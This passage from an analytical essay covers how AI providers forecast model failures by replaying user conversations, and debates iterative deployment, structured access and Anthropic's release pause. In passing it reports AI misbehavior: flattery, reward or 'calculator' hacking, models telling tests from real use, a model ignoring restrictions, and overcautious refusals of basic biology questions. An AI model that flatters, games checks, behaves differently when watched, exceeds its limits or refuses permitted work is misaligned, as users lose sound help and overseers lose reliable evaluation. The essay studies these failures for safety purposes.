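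The simulation also did better than tests made from past failures. Of 13 cases where the rate of some forbidden content had changed by that much between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12. A set of prompts that earlier models had failed on got seven right, about the same as chance. Three of its six misses concerned extremism, where the prompts had drawn no bad answers from any of the models and so could not detect a change. Thirteen cases are few, but they suggest that a model can improve on the prompts its predecessors failed on while getting worse in everyday use.

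The team revised the GPT-5.4 predictions after the launch, though before looking at the results, so they were not quite forecasts. Williams and colleagues trace most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, and have since corrected what they believe was the main difference. The error in predicting emotional reliance still matters because it concerns a harm typical of consumer apps. The graders also judged single replies, so neither the predicted nor the actual rate measures dependence that builds up over months.

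The method cannot reliably detect rare failures. With about 700,000 conversations, the audit could rule out new kinds of misbehavior only if they occur in more than about one reply in 35,000, and only if it detected every kind that appeared at least ten times. At a hypothetical 100 million replies a day, a failure just below that rate would happen almost 2,900 times a day.

Models can often tell when someone is testing them, but replaying conversations largely solves this problem. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with nearly 100% of traditional tests.

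### Whose conversations are missing

The main study left out ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, the coding tool Codex, OpenAI's own employees, Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Privacy is a good reason for several of these exclusions, but they limit the forecasts to a particular group of ChatGPT users. A model's tendency to misread contracts, for example, could go unnoticed because a lawyer would probably attach the contract or work in a company account.

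A provider that starts with a consumer app collects many conversations that it can replay in later tests. One that starts with businesses under zero data retention (ZDR) has no record of how they used the model, so it has nothing to replay when it later opens an app.

OpenAI partly filled the gap for coding agents by using its employees' work. Before GPT-5.5's internal launch, researchers used the model to replay about 120,000 Codex sessions that staff had run with GPT-5.4. They could not let an untested agent act on live systems, so another AI model imitated the results of its commands. At first, an AI judge shown a real session and an imitation mistook the imitation for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, once the imitating model had the original session, a copy of the code as it was during that session, examples of past results and read-only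 access to network services.

OpenAI's programmers are unusual users of the agent because they know the model well and work on OpenAI's code. A hospital's staff would give the same agent different tasks and permissions.

OpenAI has also tried to find failures nobody has listed by studying how users respond. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes using reasoning models to search these responses for signs that something went wrong. The approach suits chats, where an annoyed person may write back, but an automated program calling the API may never respond in words. Potts and Sudhof found that even in chats, most failures drew no overt sign of trouble.

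### How widely a provider must release a model to learn

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden leap, which is why it held back GPT-2. The company now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and therefore believes the way to make the next one safe is to release the current one and learn from it. It calls this iterative deployment.

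GPT-3's medical spam, GPT-4o's flattery and GPT-5.1's calculator hacking all support the claim that real use exposes failures laboratories miss. In July 2026, OpenAI wrote that the trouble with its long-running model had reinforced the value of iterative deployment. But only OpenAI's own staff had been using that model, so the episode supports a narrow release just as well.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argues that people should be able to use an AI system without receiving a copy they could alter. The provider keeps the model on its own servers, decides who may use it and for what, watches for abuse, and withdraws any ability that turns out to be dangerous. The paper's main reason is that a provider can't share just enough information about a system to allow only its beneficial uses. For example, Microsoft researchers published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the code that produces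 its text, because its answers were often offensive. People couldn't use the chatbot without that code, but if they found substitute code online, they could use it without restriction. A provider also can't take back information it has shared, which is a serious problem when a technology's effects are hard to forecast.

Shevlane used GPT-3's API as an early example of structured access, so the two positions overlap. The remaining dispute is over how many people a provider must admit to learn what it needs to know. A small group is enough to find failures that are fairly common and that competent users will recognize. Anthropic's staff found reckless behavior in Mythos Preview within weeks, at far lower risk than a public launch. But a provider learns little from a small group about failures that depend on people outside it, such as lonely teenagers.

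A provider can also restrict the product instead of the audience. It could give everyone the chat model but at first withhold fine-tuning, which is further training on a customer's own data, and tools that let the model act on other systems. This keeps a wide variety of users while limiting the damage, although it can't expose failures that depend on the withheld features. Staging is more valuable when a new model can do something dangerous that the last one could not, and less valuable when it is only slightly more capable, since the old model's users have already shown much of what will happen.

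Some failures are too harmful to learn about this way. A test written after a suicide comes too late for the person who died, and a biological weapon could kill a great many people before anyone wrote a test for it. OpenAI accepts part of this objection. It has written that if a model's risks became unacceptable, it might limit the model to trusted users, or release things the AI had made instead of the AI itself. The company would decide when the risks had become unacceptable.

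Learning from failures can also go wrong when the developer fixes only the symptom. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, discussing OpenAI's long-running model, wrote that iteration can work if it leads developers to the underlying problem, but that patching one marginal issue after another amounts to "sitting on a time bomb." For instance, a model trained not to post to a public contest may still ignore other restrictions. Better scores on the new tests would not show that the underlying problem was fixed, because the developer may have trained the model on very similar cases.

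Providers also control what anyone else can learn. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), by two OpenAI researchers, says that the most informative evidence about advanced models is often available only to the companies that built them. The researchers tested a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. Replaying 100,000 of these gave forecasts that were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent private data. That is surprisingly good for such old conversations, but the errors were much larger for the six categories most relevant to agents. Outsiders are therefore least able to check the products that can do the most damage on their own.

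Shevlane anticipated the objection that structured access gives providers too much power and answered that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access and require providers to admit outside researchers. This is a good answer in principle, but in most of the cases described so far, the provider has chosen both the users and which findings to publish.

### Anthropic's pause on general release

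In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had recently stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in an essay that the company's classifiers for detecting misuse were "not yet at the standard" it believes more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

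Some news coverage conflated this with a separate decision to delay training the next model from November to January at the earliest. That delay does not affect the models already on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei said he wanted better security and alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted the delay (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

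In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues more generally that the size of AI's risks depends on developers' choices, including which safeguards they build, how they test them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. Because AI is advancing faster, Amodei thinks companies must slow down enough to make these choices well. Amodei rejects a complete halt, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits are too great to give up. Anthropic hopes that accepting delays itself will push its competitors toward similar practices.

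The pause implies that the drawbacks of a public launch would currently outweigh what it would teach about misuse. Anthropic can still improve its classifiers using traffic from the models it already sells, bounties, and help from the outside evaluators it has given employee-like access. It is uncertain whether these can replace public use, although the Amazon researchers who got past Fable 5's safeguards could have done the same work in a private preview.

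Other kinds of failure are harder to find without public users. If staff and selected partners are a new model's only users for months, Anthropic will mostly collect examples of coding and security work, and its tests will reflect them. The complaints that Fable 5 refused basic biology questions came from ordinary customers. During a pause, customers can't report such refusals by the new model, and their conversations can't reveal how it treats someone in distress.

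In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed several of Amodei's legislative proposals but called the level of safety Anthropic aims for "woefully inadequate" and objected that the company is racing toward superintelligence at the same time. The pause is also voluntary, so Anthropic decides when its classifiers are good enough.

### When every channel opens on the same day

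OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 in an app, a coding tool and an API simultaneously, which makes the order of channels irrelevant for many failures. If a model makes mistakes in arithmetic, it will make them in every channel, and the provider can correct the model for all its customers as soon as one of them reports the problem.

However, reports arrive faster from some channels than from others. Screenshots of GPT-4o's flattery spread over a weekend, while a mistake inside a company may take months to surface, or may never surface. So the consumer app will often act as the first channel even when it opens on the same day as the others. The provider also bases its tests before such a launch on earlier models. Williams and colleagues forecast GPT-5.4's behavior from ChatGPT users' conversations with GPT-5.2, and those forecasts would have been the same whichever channels GPT-5.4 entered first.

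The order of testing and release matters most when nobody can undo the harm. Suppose an agent sends private files to a stranger once in 100,000 sessions. If the provider first runs 300,000 independent sessions with dummy files, it has a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, provided someone checks. If it instead opens the agent to hospitals and they run a million sessions on the first day, it should expect about ten leaks of real patients' records that day. The provider can then repair the agent but can't make those records private again. Publishing a model's weights can't be undone either, as Meta found with LLaMA.

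Contracts make some early choices hard to reverse. A provider that has promised businesses zero data retention needs their agreement before it can keep records, and those businesses may have made promises to their own clients. Customers objected to Anthropic's 30-day rule for this reason, and more than five months passed before they could keep the records themselves. A provider that begins with a short retention period can drop it later far more easily.

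Providers tend to keep measuring the same failures even when no contract requires it. OpenAI tracks the same 20 categories across GPT-5 models so that it can tell whether a rate has risen. The longer such a series runs, the more comparisons a company loses by changing it, and a category added to suit a new channel starts with no history and few examples. To catch failures that the existing categories miss, providers can have people review randomly chosen sessions from every channel without a list of failures to look for. Where a contract prevents the provider from reading the sessions, the customer would have to review them and agree to share its findings.
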